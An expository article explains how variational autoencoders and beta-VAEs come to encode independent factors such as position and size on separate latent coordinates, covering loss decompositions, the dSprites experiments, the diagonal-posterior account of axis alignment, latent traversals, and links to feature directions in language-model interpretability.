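# Disentangled latent representations in variational autoencoders and the search for interpretable directions in neural network activations

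## What are latent coordinates and feature directions?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to encode data as a list of numbers, each standing for one property of the data. For pictures of a single shape on a plain background, one number would track the shape's horizontal position and another its size. Interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained neural networks, similarly looks for directions in the numbers a language model computes that each correspond to one concept, such as the past tense. The two fields share much of their mathematics and one central difficulty, which is that the same data can usually be encoded in many ways, and in most of them no single number has a particular meaning.

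Factors of variation are the properties that vary across a dataset. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual model of how data are generated, in which a process first draws values for the factors and then produces an observation, such as an image, from those values. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to a single factor. Locatello and colleagues instead give the intuition that a change in one factor should change a single coordinate. The two criteria give different results when two coordinates both track size, because each coordinate responds to a single factor but a change in size moves both. Locatello and colleagues also note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted.

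### From autoencoder to variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the input from the code alone. Each number in the code is a latent coordinate, "latent" because it doesn't appear in the data. Training adjusts both halves to bring the rebuilt input close to the original, and it needs no labels because the input is the target. For example, a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 4,096 values. If the pictures differ only in the position and size of a white square, three numbers are enough to rebuild any of them, two for position and one for size. An autoencoder with a three-number code has to learn those numbers, or an equivalent set, to rebuild the pictures accurately.

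The encoder could instead store the sum of the square's horizontal and vertical positions in one coordinate and their difference in another, and a suitable decoder would rebuild the square just as well. When Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), they treated it as already well known that good reconstruction does not by itself produce a useful representation.

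A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code. For each latent coordinate j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ². The network draws a random number εⱼ from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, and passes z to the decoder, which produces the reconstruction x̂. Because all the randomness is in ε, z depends smoothly on μ and σ, so gradient descent can still adjust the encoder's weights. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

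The loss that training minimises has two terms. For real-valued data it reads, up to a constant:

loss(x) = (1/2τ²) · average of ‖x − x̂‖² + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between input and output, averaged over the random draws. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, derives it by assuming that the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian with variance τ², so a smaller τ gives errors more weight. For black-and-white pixels, Kingma and Welling use a different likelihood in the same role. The sum on the right is the KL term. A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's Gaussian for this input with the prior, a standard Gaussian over all the coordinates. In *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), which gives the same formula, the encoder outputs log σⱼ², and the program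 exponentiates this to get the variance.

The KL term is 0 for a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1. If the coordinate keeps those values for every input, it carries no information, because the decoder receives pure noise. To make the coordinate useful, the encoder has to vary the mean across inputs or shrink the variance, and both increase the KL term. For example, a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a KL term of about 3.8, mostly from the μ² and log parts. Training therefore favors using a coordinate only where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the increase in the KL term.

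The penalty pushes the codes of different inputs into one region, where they overlap, so nearby codes have to decode to similar things. Without it, *Mathematics of Data Science* explains, the model could assign every input its own narrow region far from the others, leaving a "fractured" latent space. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs of a face, Kingma and Welling found that extra latent coordinates did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of this objective.

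The two terms of the loss come from a single derivation. Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the negative of the loss is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The gap between the two is a second KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact distribution that the decoder and the prior imply. Lowering the loss therefore tends to improve the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. A beta-VAE multiplies the loss's KL term by a constant, usually above 1, in the hope that the added pressure will put each factor on its own coordinate.

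### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Much interpretability work looks at the residual stream, a vector for each token that accumulates updates from the layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as computing its update from the current vector and adding it back, so information added early can persist to the end.

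A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through an element-wise non-linearity, a function applied to each coordinate separately, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. They call other coordinates "units" or "dimensions".

A direction assigns one weight to each coordinate, w = (w₁, …, w_d), and is usually scaled to length 1. The sum w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d measures how far an activation h lies along w, and adding a multiple of w to h moves the activation along w. A neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. A feature direction is a direction along which the activation moves when one concept is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a sum. If two concepts with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂,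 the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. This sum is linear in the strengths, but the strengths may depend on the text in a very complicated way.

In a hypothetical layer with two coordinates, the past tense might move the activation by (0.71, 0.71) and a question might move it by (0.71, −0.71).

| Sentence | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Along "past tense" | Along "question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-tense statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
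| Past-tense statement | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Present-tense question | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Past-tense question | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When plotted, the four points form a square standing on one corner. Coordinate 2 is 0 for both a present-tense statement and a past-tense question, so anyone who looked at that neuron alone would struggle to name what it represents. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each axis correspond to one concept, without moving the points or changing the distances between them.

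Some trained networks behave roughly like this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) took a vision network's representation of a pink ball, subtracted its representation of a ball, and added the difference to its representation of an elephant. The result was close to the representation of a pink elephant, so the difference works as a direction for "pink". They also compared the sum of the representations of two separate pictures with the representation of one picture showing both things. Across ten further examples, the match inside the network was well above their baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, and the subtraction works only for a concept that someone has already thought of and can isolate with a pair of inputs, so it can't discover unknown concepts.

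*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature by more than its geometry. The feature's activity must predict that the concept is present and be causally relevant to it, so that increasing or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The survey also allows shapes other than a straight line, though in practice many methods look for directions.

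The designer of a VAE chooses the loss and trains the network from scratch so that its latent coordinates will be meaningful. An interpretability researcher usually starts with a language model already trained to predict the next token, a task that does not reward meaningful coordinates. In the model's residual stream, the coordinates are close to arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues make the argument for word embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹, changes the coordinates but leaves every output exactly the same.

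An element-wise non-linearity breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates would change what the network computes. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues expect neurons, in their narrow sense of the word, to be more likely to be individually meaningful. Many such neurons still respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. The main tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, which takes a model's activations as its data and reconstructs each one from a few active latents.

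### When two descriptions fit equally well

Something is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the latents. The simplest failure needs only a VAE's decoder and two latent coordinates. Let z₁ be the horizontal position of a shape and z₂ its size, both drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

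A two-dimensional standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so the rotated coordinates u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A second model can use u and v with a decoder that reverses the rotation and then draws the picture as before. It produces the same pictures with the same probabilities as the first model, although u and v each mix position with size. Unlabelled pictures, however many there are, therefore give no reason to prefer one model over the other without some further assumption. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a code disentangled with respect to one of two such models must be entangled with respect to the other.

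Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity, though they have a strong intuition about the right answer. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which correspond to u and v, seem to be mixtures. The intuition may well be correct, but a method needs a criterion that distinguishes the two pairs to apply it.

The usefulness of an identifiability result depends on which changes to the coordinates it allows. If z₁ and z₂ are swapped, or one of them is doubled, each coordinate still represents a single factor, but a rotation mixes the factors. Theorists often prove that a network recovers the factors "up to a linear transformation", which allows rotation and shear and so leaves the axes undetermined. Klindt and colleagues start from such a result for networks trained to classify objects, then assume sparsity, meaning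 that only a few factors are active at once, to narrow the ambiguity to order and scale.

The word "identifiable" also has two meanings. It can mean that a method recovers the true factors, or that it gives the same answer from every training run, whatever the random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices). A method that always recovers the full set of true factors will give the same answer each time, so disagreement between runs suggests a problem. But runs can also agree without recovering the true factors. Suppose that in some collection of text most questions were in the past tense and most statements in the present. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, would then return the same blend of "past tense" and "question" every time, something like coordinate 1 in the table above.

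Researchers can test directly whether a model has recovered the true factors if they made the data themselves. In an artificial image set, a program draws each picture from known values of position, size and so on, and the recovered factors can be compared with those values. Nobody has a list of the true factors for a language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) therefore trains sparse autoencoders from three random seeds and measures how closely their directions match, using this consistency as a substitute for ground truth. This is a reasonable check on the training method, but it cannot detect an error that every run shares.

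A true list of factors may not exist for language at all. Klindt and colleagues assume one in their argument but concede that the assumption is "somewhat controversial". Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions of a feature without settling on any with confidence. They hesitated to require that humans understand it, since a network that predicts protein structure might use a chemical property nobody has yet described. They provisionally defined a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that passes a causal test, such as one that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests, may be only one of several structures inside the model that represent refusal.

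## How does a beta-VAE give each factor its own coordinate?

The loss that a beta-VAE minimises is

loss(x) = reconstruction term + β · KL term

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE loss. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) derived the formula in *β-VAE* from a constrained problem, reconstructing the data as accurately as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. Beta sets how heavily the loss penalises each unit of KL. They expected a large beta to restrict how much information the code could carry and to pull the codes towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent of one another. They hypothesised that if the images came from independent factors, the most efficient code under this penalty would give each factor its own coordinate. The argument doesn't explain why the code would use the right axes rather than a rotated set, because rotation leaves the prior unchanged.

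### The dSprites experiment

To test the idea, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, a dataset now called dSprites. It contains one image for every combination of three shapes (a square, an oval and a heart), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. They trained a beta-VAE with ten latent coordinates and β = 4 on the images, without labels.

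To score a model, Higgins et al. generated pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the rest. A linear classifier then predicted which factor was shared from the differences between the images' latent codes.

| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% |
| Top ten PCA components | 84.9% |
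| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE (β = 1) | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Top ten ICA components | 42.03% |

DC-IGN matched the beta-VAE but was trained with some information about the factors. InfoGAN is an unsupervised method built on a different kind of image generator, and independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding statistically independent directions in the pixels. Among the methods that used no labels, principal component analysis (PCA) came closest to the beta-VAE, although it is linear.

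In the trained beta-VAE, two coordinates tracked horizontal and vertical position, one tracked size, and two more tracked rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine. None of the five tracked shape. The rotation coordinates also depended on the shape. They went through one cycle per full turn for a heart and four for a square, which looks the same after every quarter turn. Higgins and colleagues call the result good but not perfect.

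A high score on this test also doesn't guarantee that the model encodes every factor. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) describe a beta-VAE, trained on the same images, that encoded position and size but not rotation. It still scored 100% when they left shape out of the test.

As Higgins and colleagues raised β, disentanglement first improved and then got worse. The model mixed the factors when β was too low, and a β that was too high left it without enough capacity to represent each factor separately, so it compressed them together. They used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. These values are not directly comparable, because the size of the reconstruction term depends on the number of pixels and that of the KL term on the number of coordinates. Higher values also tended to produce blurrier reconstructions and to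 lose factors that changed only a few pixels.

### What a small code stores first

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, explain the blur and the missing factors by treating each latent coordinate as a noisy communication channel. The average KL term is an upper limit on the information the code carries about each image, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A higher beta increases the penalty on each nat, so training keeps only the information that most reduces the reconstruction error.

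One experiment used images of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates. Its code also had breaks, where a small step made the dot jump or produced two dots at once. A beta-VAE with β = 150 used two coordinates, and small steps along either one moved the dot smoothly. The stronger penalty makes the codes overlap more, so neighbouring codes have to decode to similar images.

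To find out which factors a limited code would keep, Burgess and colleagues built a simplified model that received the true factors of each dSprites image instead of its pixels. The model added a learned amount of noise to each factor and drew the image from the noisy values. They gradually raised the total information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, the model used all its capacity for horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. The reconstructions showed only position at 3.1 nats, size as well at 7.3, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels from its true place gets many pixels wrong, whereas drawing a heart in the right place at the wrong angle gets most of them right.

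The experiment is good evidence about the order in which factors enter a code, but it cannot explain why each factor gets its own coordinate, because every factor had a separate channel from the start.

The capacity rule can be worked out exactly in a linear model. Suppose the data are two uncorrelated measurements with different variances, and the decoder is linear and assumes noise of variance 1. Dividing the whole loss by β does not move its minimum, but it changes the assumed noise variance from 1 to β. Raising β is therefore equivalent to assuming noisier data, and variation smaller than the noise isn't worth encoding. At the optimum, the coordinate for a measurement of variance λ has an average KL of ½ ln(λ/β) nats if λ is larger than β, and zero otherwise.

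| β | KL of coordinate for variance 5 | KL of coordinate for variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 2 or more, the second coordinate carries no information. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution for a given input (the approximate posterior) has become identical to the prior. Collapse can be useful, since it removes coordinates that aren't needed to represent the data. When Burgess and colleagues trained a ten-coordinate model on a coloured version of dSprites, two coordinates ended with a KL of effectively zero. Collapse is harmful when a real factor falls below the threshold, as seems to have happened to rotation in Kim and Mnih's example.

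Since a high beta loses detail and a low one disentangles poorly, Burgess and colleagues proposed raising the latent capacity during training. Their objective, which later papers call AnnealedVAE, replaces the KL penalty with γ · |KL − C|. This pulls the average KL towards a target capacity C. For dSprites they set γ to 1,000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, so that the model could learn position first and add the other factors later. They report sharp reconstructions and clean separation of the factors, including shape, but their evidence is latent traversals judged by eye.

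### Which part of the KL term matters?

Raising beta penalises several things together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separate them by averaging the KL term over the dataset:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, q(zⱼ) is the distribution of coordinate j alone, and p is the prior. The mutual information, I(x; z), measures how much information a code contains about the image that produced it. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another, and is zero exactly when they are independent. The final sum, the per-coordinate KL, measures how far each coordinate's overall distribution is from a standard Gaussian.

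In the linear example with β = 1, the average KL is 0.80 + 0.35 = 1.15 nats. If the data are Gaussian, the codes of the whole dataset form an exact standard Gaussian, so the other two terms are zero and all 1.15 nats are mutual information.

A beta-VAE multiplies all three terms by the same constant. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the penalty on mutual information limits the capacity of the code. The other two terms push the overall distribution of codes towards a prior with independent coordinates. Burgess and colleagues emphasise the capacity limit in their explanation of disentanglement. Kim and Mnih argue that the extra penalty on mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable, because it discards information that the decoder needs. They point out that InfoGAN disentangles by rewarding mutual information between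 its images and part of its code. Chen and colleagues attribute the beta-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation.

Several variants change the objective to act on a narrower part of the KL term.

| Method | Change to the VAE loss | Part of the average KL affected |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β | All three parts equally |
| AnnealedVAE | Pulls the KL term towards a rising target | The total, whatever its make-up |
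| Beta-TCVAE | Multiplies only the total correlation by β | Total correlation |
| FactorVAE | Adds γ times the total correlation | Total correlation |
| DIP-VAE | Penalises covariance between coordinates | Linear dependence, which is some of what total correlation measures |

Beta-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) and FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) have equivalent objectives. An ordinary VAE's objective already includes the total correlation once, so adding it γ more times, as FactorVAE does, is the same as setting β to 1 + γ in beta-TCVAE. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is difficult because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE trains a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. If the coordinates are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the second network does no better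 than chance. Beta-TCVAE estimates the total correlation directly from each small batch of training images.

DIP-VAE uses a simpler penalty, which Kim and Mnih describe as matching the covariance of the codes without constraining their means or higher moments. But coordinates can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. For instance, if z₁ is a standard Gaussian and z₂ = z₁², their covariance is zero even though z₁ determines z₂.

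Chen and colleagues compared beta-TCVAE with the beta-VAE on dSprites and on rendered 3D faces. At higher values of beta, beta-TCVAE separated the known factors and modeled the data better than the beta-VAE. Removing the penalty on mutual information entirely made no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence that a beta-VAE can disentangle without its tighter limit on capacity. The choice among these objectives may matter less than their designers hoped, though, since Locatello and colleagues found across some 12,000 trained models that hyperparameters and random seeds had more influence.

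Low total correlation is also not enough to give each factor its own coordinate. Kim and Mnih observe that it is zero when every coordinate has collapsed and the code carries no information. It can also be zero when the coordinates mix factors, because the coordinates of a standard Gaussian stay independent under any rotation, so something else has to align them with the factors.

### Why the axes line up

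Burgess and colleagues suspected that factors align with coordinates because the encoder's noise is independent across coordinates. For each input, the encoder outputs one variance per coordinate and no covariances. This is called a diagonal posterior, because the covariance matrix has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. With two coordinates, the noise forms an ellipse whose axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. If the best ellipse would be tilted, the encoder can only approximate it, which increases the loss.

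In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed that restricting the encoder's covariance to a diagonal matrix breaks the symmetry between rotated codes. Without this restriction, the VAE loss stays the same however the code is rotated. They assume that designers chose the diagonal form for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

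The linear example from earlier shows the effect. Let z₁ and z₂ have the standard Gaussian prior N(0, I), and let the decoder be diag(2, 1) with noise of variance 1. The data are then

x₁ = 2z₁ + noise and x₂ = z₂ + noise,

with variances 5 and 2 as before. Given a particular x, Bayes' rule determines exactly how uncertain each latent coordinate is. The convenient quantity is precision, the inverse of variance. The prior contributes 1 to each coordinate, and the data contribute the square of the decoder's scale:

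- precision of z₁: 1 + 2² = 5
- precision of z₂: 1 + 1² = 2

The exact posterior's precision matrix is diag(5, 2), with no off-diagonal entries, so a diagonal encoder can match it perfectly. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation before producing the data. The model assigns the same probability to every x as before, but the precision matrix in the new coordinates is

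| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **u₁** | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **u₂** | 1.5 | 3.5 |

(or −1.5 off the diagonal, for a rotation in the other direction). The uncertainty in u₁ and u₂ is now correlated, which a diagonal encoder can't express. The best it can do is to give each coordinate a variance of 1/3.5. The KL divergence between this approximation and the exact posterior is

½ ln(3.5² / (5 × 2)) = ½ ln(12.25/10) ≈ 0.10 nats.

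This amount is added to the loss for every input, with no offsetting benefit. At a general angle θ the penalty is ½ ln(1 + 0.225 sin² 2θ), which is about 0.03 nats at 15 degrees and 0.08 at 30. It returns to zero at 90 degrees, where the two coordinates have swapped. Gradient descent can therefore follow a slope from any mixed code towards an aligned one, except at exactly 45 degrees, where the penalty peaks.

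If the decoder were diag(2, 2) instead, the precision matrix would be diag(5, 5), which stays the same under every rotation. A diagonal encoder would match the posterior exactly at any angle, so the penalty would always be zero and would not determine the axes.

A real decoder is not linear, but close to any given code it behaves approximately like a matrix. Column j of this matrix, the Jacobian, lists how each pixel changes when coordinate j moves slightly. Rolínek and colleagues consider the extra reconstruction error caused by the encoder's noise. For small noise this is

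Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²,

where ‖cⱼ‖ is the length of column j. The KL term makes small variances expensive, because it contains −log σⱼ² for each coordinate, so they hold the total of these logarithms fixed. The best arrangement gives less noise to coordinates with long columns, and the error that remains is proportional to a power of the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latents changes the individual lengths but not the area (or volume) that the columns span. For a fixed area, the product of two lengths is smallest when they meet at a right angle. The theorem accordingly finds that the columns are orthogonal at every global minimum of this simplified problem.

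They give an example with two latents x and y and a decoder that outputs (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). With the best choice of variances, the error from the noise is 24.5 in their units. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees raises it to 52.4. Rotating them by about five degrees instead lowers it to about 23.2, because the decoder's two columns, originally about 109 degrees apart, become perpendicular. If x and y were the true factors, minimising this error would therefore mix them slightly.

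The theorem holds the rest of the loss fixed and assumes that each coordinate is either precise or idle, a condition called the polarised regime. In the beta-VAEs that Rolínek and colleagues tested, an approximation based on this regime stayed within 3% of the true KL term for more than 90% of training. The theorem also applies to ordinary VAEs, which suggests that beta helps mainly by bringing the model into this regime.

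In their most direct test, they removed the restriction on the encoder by letting it output a full covariance matrix, so it could tilt its noise freely. On dSprites, the ordinary beta-VAE scored 0.33 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1, the VAE 0.21, the full-covariance version of the beta-VAE 0.12 and a plain autoencoder 0.09. The added freedom removed most of the disentanglement, as the theory predicts. The decoder's columns were also further from orthogonal in the full-covariance version than in the ordinary beta-VAE. Among repeated runs of the ordinary beta-VAE, those with more nearly orthogonal columns tended to score higher.

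In a test with linear networks and data generated from a square, four training runs returned four arbitrary rotations when both factors had the same scale, and the average score was 0.51. The average rose to 0.76 when one factor's scale was 1.2 times the other's, and to 0.98 at 1.5 times.

On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that the position coordinates lined up with the horizontal and vertical, and that such alignment was very common. The linear account doesn't predict this, because horizontal and vertical position received equal capacity in Burgess and colleagues' experiment, which would leave their axes free to rotate. A plausible explanation is that the non-linear decoder makes the two scales unequal at most points. The positions are spread evenly over a square, but the codes have to resemble a round Gaussian cloud, so the decoder has to stretch the middle of each coordinate and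 compress the ends. At the code (0, 2), a small step in the first coordinate would then move the shape about seven times as far as the same step in the second.

*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) demonstrates a similar effect on a cloud of points made up of small clusters. A linear VAE aligned its axes with the overall variance, whereas a non-linear VAE followed the shape of the individual clusters. The paper also proves that a simplified linear VAE chooses the same directions as PCA.

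*Embrace the Gap: VAEs Perform Independent Mechanism Analysis* (2022) connects VAEs to a framework that assumes each factor affects the data in its own separate way. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) accepts that raising beta works in experiments but still describes the rationale for it as "not entirely clear".

### Altering the images to break the alignment

If the axes follow local variance, it should be possible to spoil a beta-VAE's disentanglement by slightly changing the variance without changing the factors. Zietlow and colleagues did this for dSprites and Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes each containing a single object. They first trained a beta-VAE several times on the original images and kept the most disentangled run and the most entangled one. They then trained another network to alter each image by adding a faint pattern computed from the image's true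 factors. This network was trained to make the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. On dSprites, where black is 0 and white is 1, the pattern could change each pixel by at most 0.1. The limit on Shapes3D was 0.175.

They trained new models on the altered images, and others on a control set with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the mutual information gap, averaged over ten runs. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when each factor has one coordinate to itself.

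| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, every kind of VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images and none did on the noisy ones, so the drop came from the structure of the pattern rather than its size. The beta-VAE's score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder, 0.06. The dSprites results are less convincing because random noise also reduced the scores, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the designed pattern. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images vary so little that noise hides the weaker factors,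 such as rotation.

PCL, which is not a VAE, was unaffected. It learns from the order of images in a sequence, which gives it information that a beta-VAE lacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because SlowVAE's score fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Shapes3D even though it also uses sequences and its factors are identifiable in theory. Retuning the models helped little. Much stronger regularisation raised some of the scores again, but only once the models had started to shut down needed coordinates.

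Because Zietlow and colleagues optimised the pattern to defeat VAEs, the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary data would cause the same failure. It does show that a beta-VAE can fail to separate the factors even when the images still contain all of them and look almost the same as the originals. The coordinates follow local variance, so they are meaningful only where that variance happens to match properties people care about.

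The experiments described here date from 2017 to 2021, and nearly all used small synthetic images. In dSprites, position and size each change many pixels in distinct ways, which suits a method that finds large, orthogonal effects. Real-world data may suit it less well, because a change in lighting can alter every pixel of a photograph, while a change in facial expression alters only a few. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether natural data reliably have the structure that allowed the method to work on the benchmarks.

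## What do latent traversals and disentanglement scores measure?

The simplest way to find out what a latent coordinate represents is to change it and look at the resulting picture. This is called a latent traversal and needs no labels. Researchers who know the true factors can also compute a disentanglement score, a number that summarises how the coordinates relate to those factors.

### Moving one coordinate

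A traversal has four steps:

1. Encode one image, the seed, and take the encoder's means as its code.
2. Pick one coordinate and step it through its usual range, leaving the others at their encoded values.
3. Decode the code at each step.
4. Lay the pictures side by side and note what changes.

Higgins and colleagues varied each coordinate from −3 to 3, three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean, and repeated this from several seed images. On photographs of celebrities, changing one coordinate of an ordinary VAE turned the head but also changed the expression, the apparent gender and the presence of glasses. A beta-VAE separated head angle from these other features. When they had no labels, they chose beta by inspecting traversals. On dSprites, the values they chose by eye closely matched those that did best on their disentanglement score.

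A latent traversal produces the images g(z + t·eⱼ), where g is the decoder, z is the seed image's code, t is the size of the step, and eⱼ is 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. For small t, the image changes by about t times column j of the decoder's Jacobian at z. A traversal is therefore evidence about how the decoder behaves near one code, and the encoder only supplies the starting point.

A coordinate can change only one factor in the decoder's output even though the encoder computes it from several. Suppose that z₁ = position + size and z₂ = size, so the decoder has to compute position as z₁ − z₂. Raising z₁ alone moves the shape without resizing it, but z₁ isn't a measure of position alone, because it also rises when the input shape gets larger. The mixture is visible only in the traversal of z₂, where the shape grows and moves backwards at the same time. Higgins and colleagues checked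 the encoder separately by plotting each coordinate's average value against the true position, size and rotation, which requires labels.

A traversal can also miss part of a factor that several coordinates share, as with the sine and cosine coordinates for rotation in the dSprites beta-VAE. Suppose a seed's two rotation coordinates are (0, 1), which corresponds to 90 degrees, and the first is swept from −3 to 3. If the decoder responds only to the angle of the point, the shape turns from about 162 degrees to 18 and never shows the other half of the circle. Most codes in the sweep also lie far from the circle of codes that real images produce. The observer sees two rows of partial rotations and has to infer that both show the same factor.

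Published traversals are usually selected examples. In a figure comparing beta-TCVAE with the beta-VAE, Chen and colleagues swept some coordinates in only one direction because the attribute appeared only on that side. They also chose the beta-VAE coordinates closest in meaning to the beta-TCVAE ones. Both choices are disclosed and reasonable for an illustration, but the figure can't show how typical the examples are. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for noticing that a model has failed but unsuitable for comparing methods, because a person would have to judge many seed images, training runs and stages of training for the comparison to be fair. They add that traversals were the only viable option when the factors were unknown.

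### Directions in image GANs

The same procedure works for any direction w, by decoding z + t·w. Researchers developed this idea mainly on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, against a second network that classifies images as generated or real. The random vector usually comes from a standard Gaussian, so its coordinate axes have no special status. A basic GAN also has no encoder, so a traversal starts from a random code.

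In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions with principal component analysis (PCA). Their method is simplest for StyleGAN, a generator that first passes the random vector z through a small network to get a second vector, w. They sampled a million values of z, computed w for each, and took the principal components of these w vectors as candidate directions. BigGAN, another generator, has no w, so they ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer, then used linear regression to find the direction in z that best matched each component.

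In GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues judged the PCA directions by eye, using sliders, and named them by hand. As a control, they fixed the first 8 principal coordinates of a StyleGAN2 model of cats and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead gave no such separation. They also compared some of their edits with directions that earlier researchers had found using labels or pretrained classifiers. Several matched closely, though the PCA versions tended to be slightly more entangled.

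In StyleGAN2, the principal coordinates were almost independent. Each had an entropy between 6.9 and 8.7 bits, and no pair shared more than 0.3 bits. Even so, each direction did not control a single concept, since the second component for faces changed both head rotation and apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying the change only at the generator's first three layers.

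The effect of a direction also depended on the starting image. A "wrinkles" direction aged adult faces but barely changed a child's face. One BigGAN direction made images bluer, which could mean winter for one class of object and night for another. A traversal from a single seed would miss these differences. The usable range also varied, from about 2 standard deviations for head rotation to as many as 20 for the roundness of a face. A fixed range can therefore make one direction look inactive and push another into unrealistic images.

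*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) confirmed that GANSpace produces many high-quality edits and that some are highly entangled. Replacing GANSpace's PCA with independent component analysis made the edits better and less entangled.

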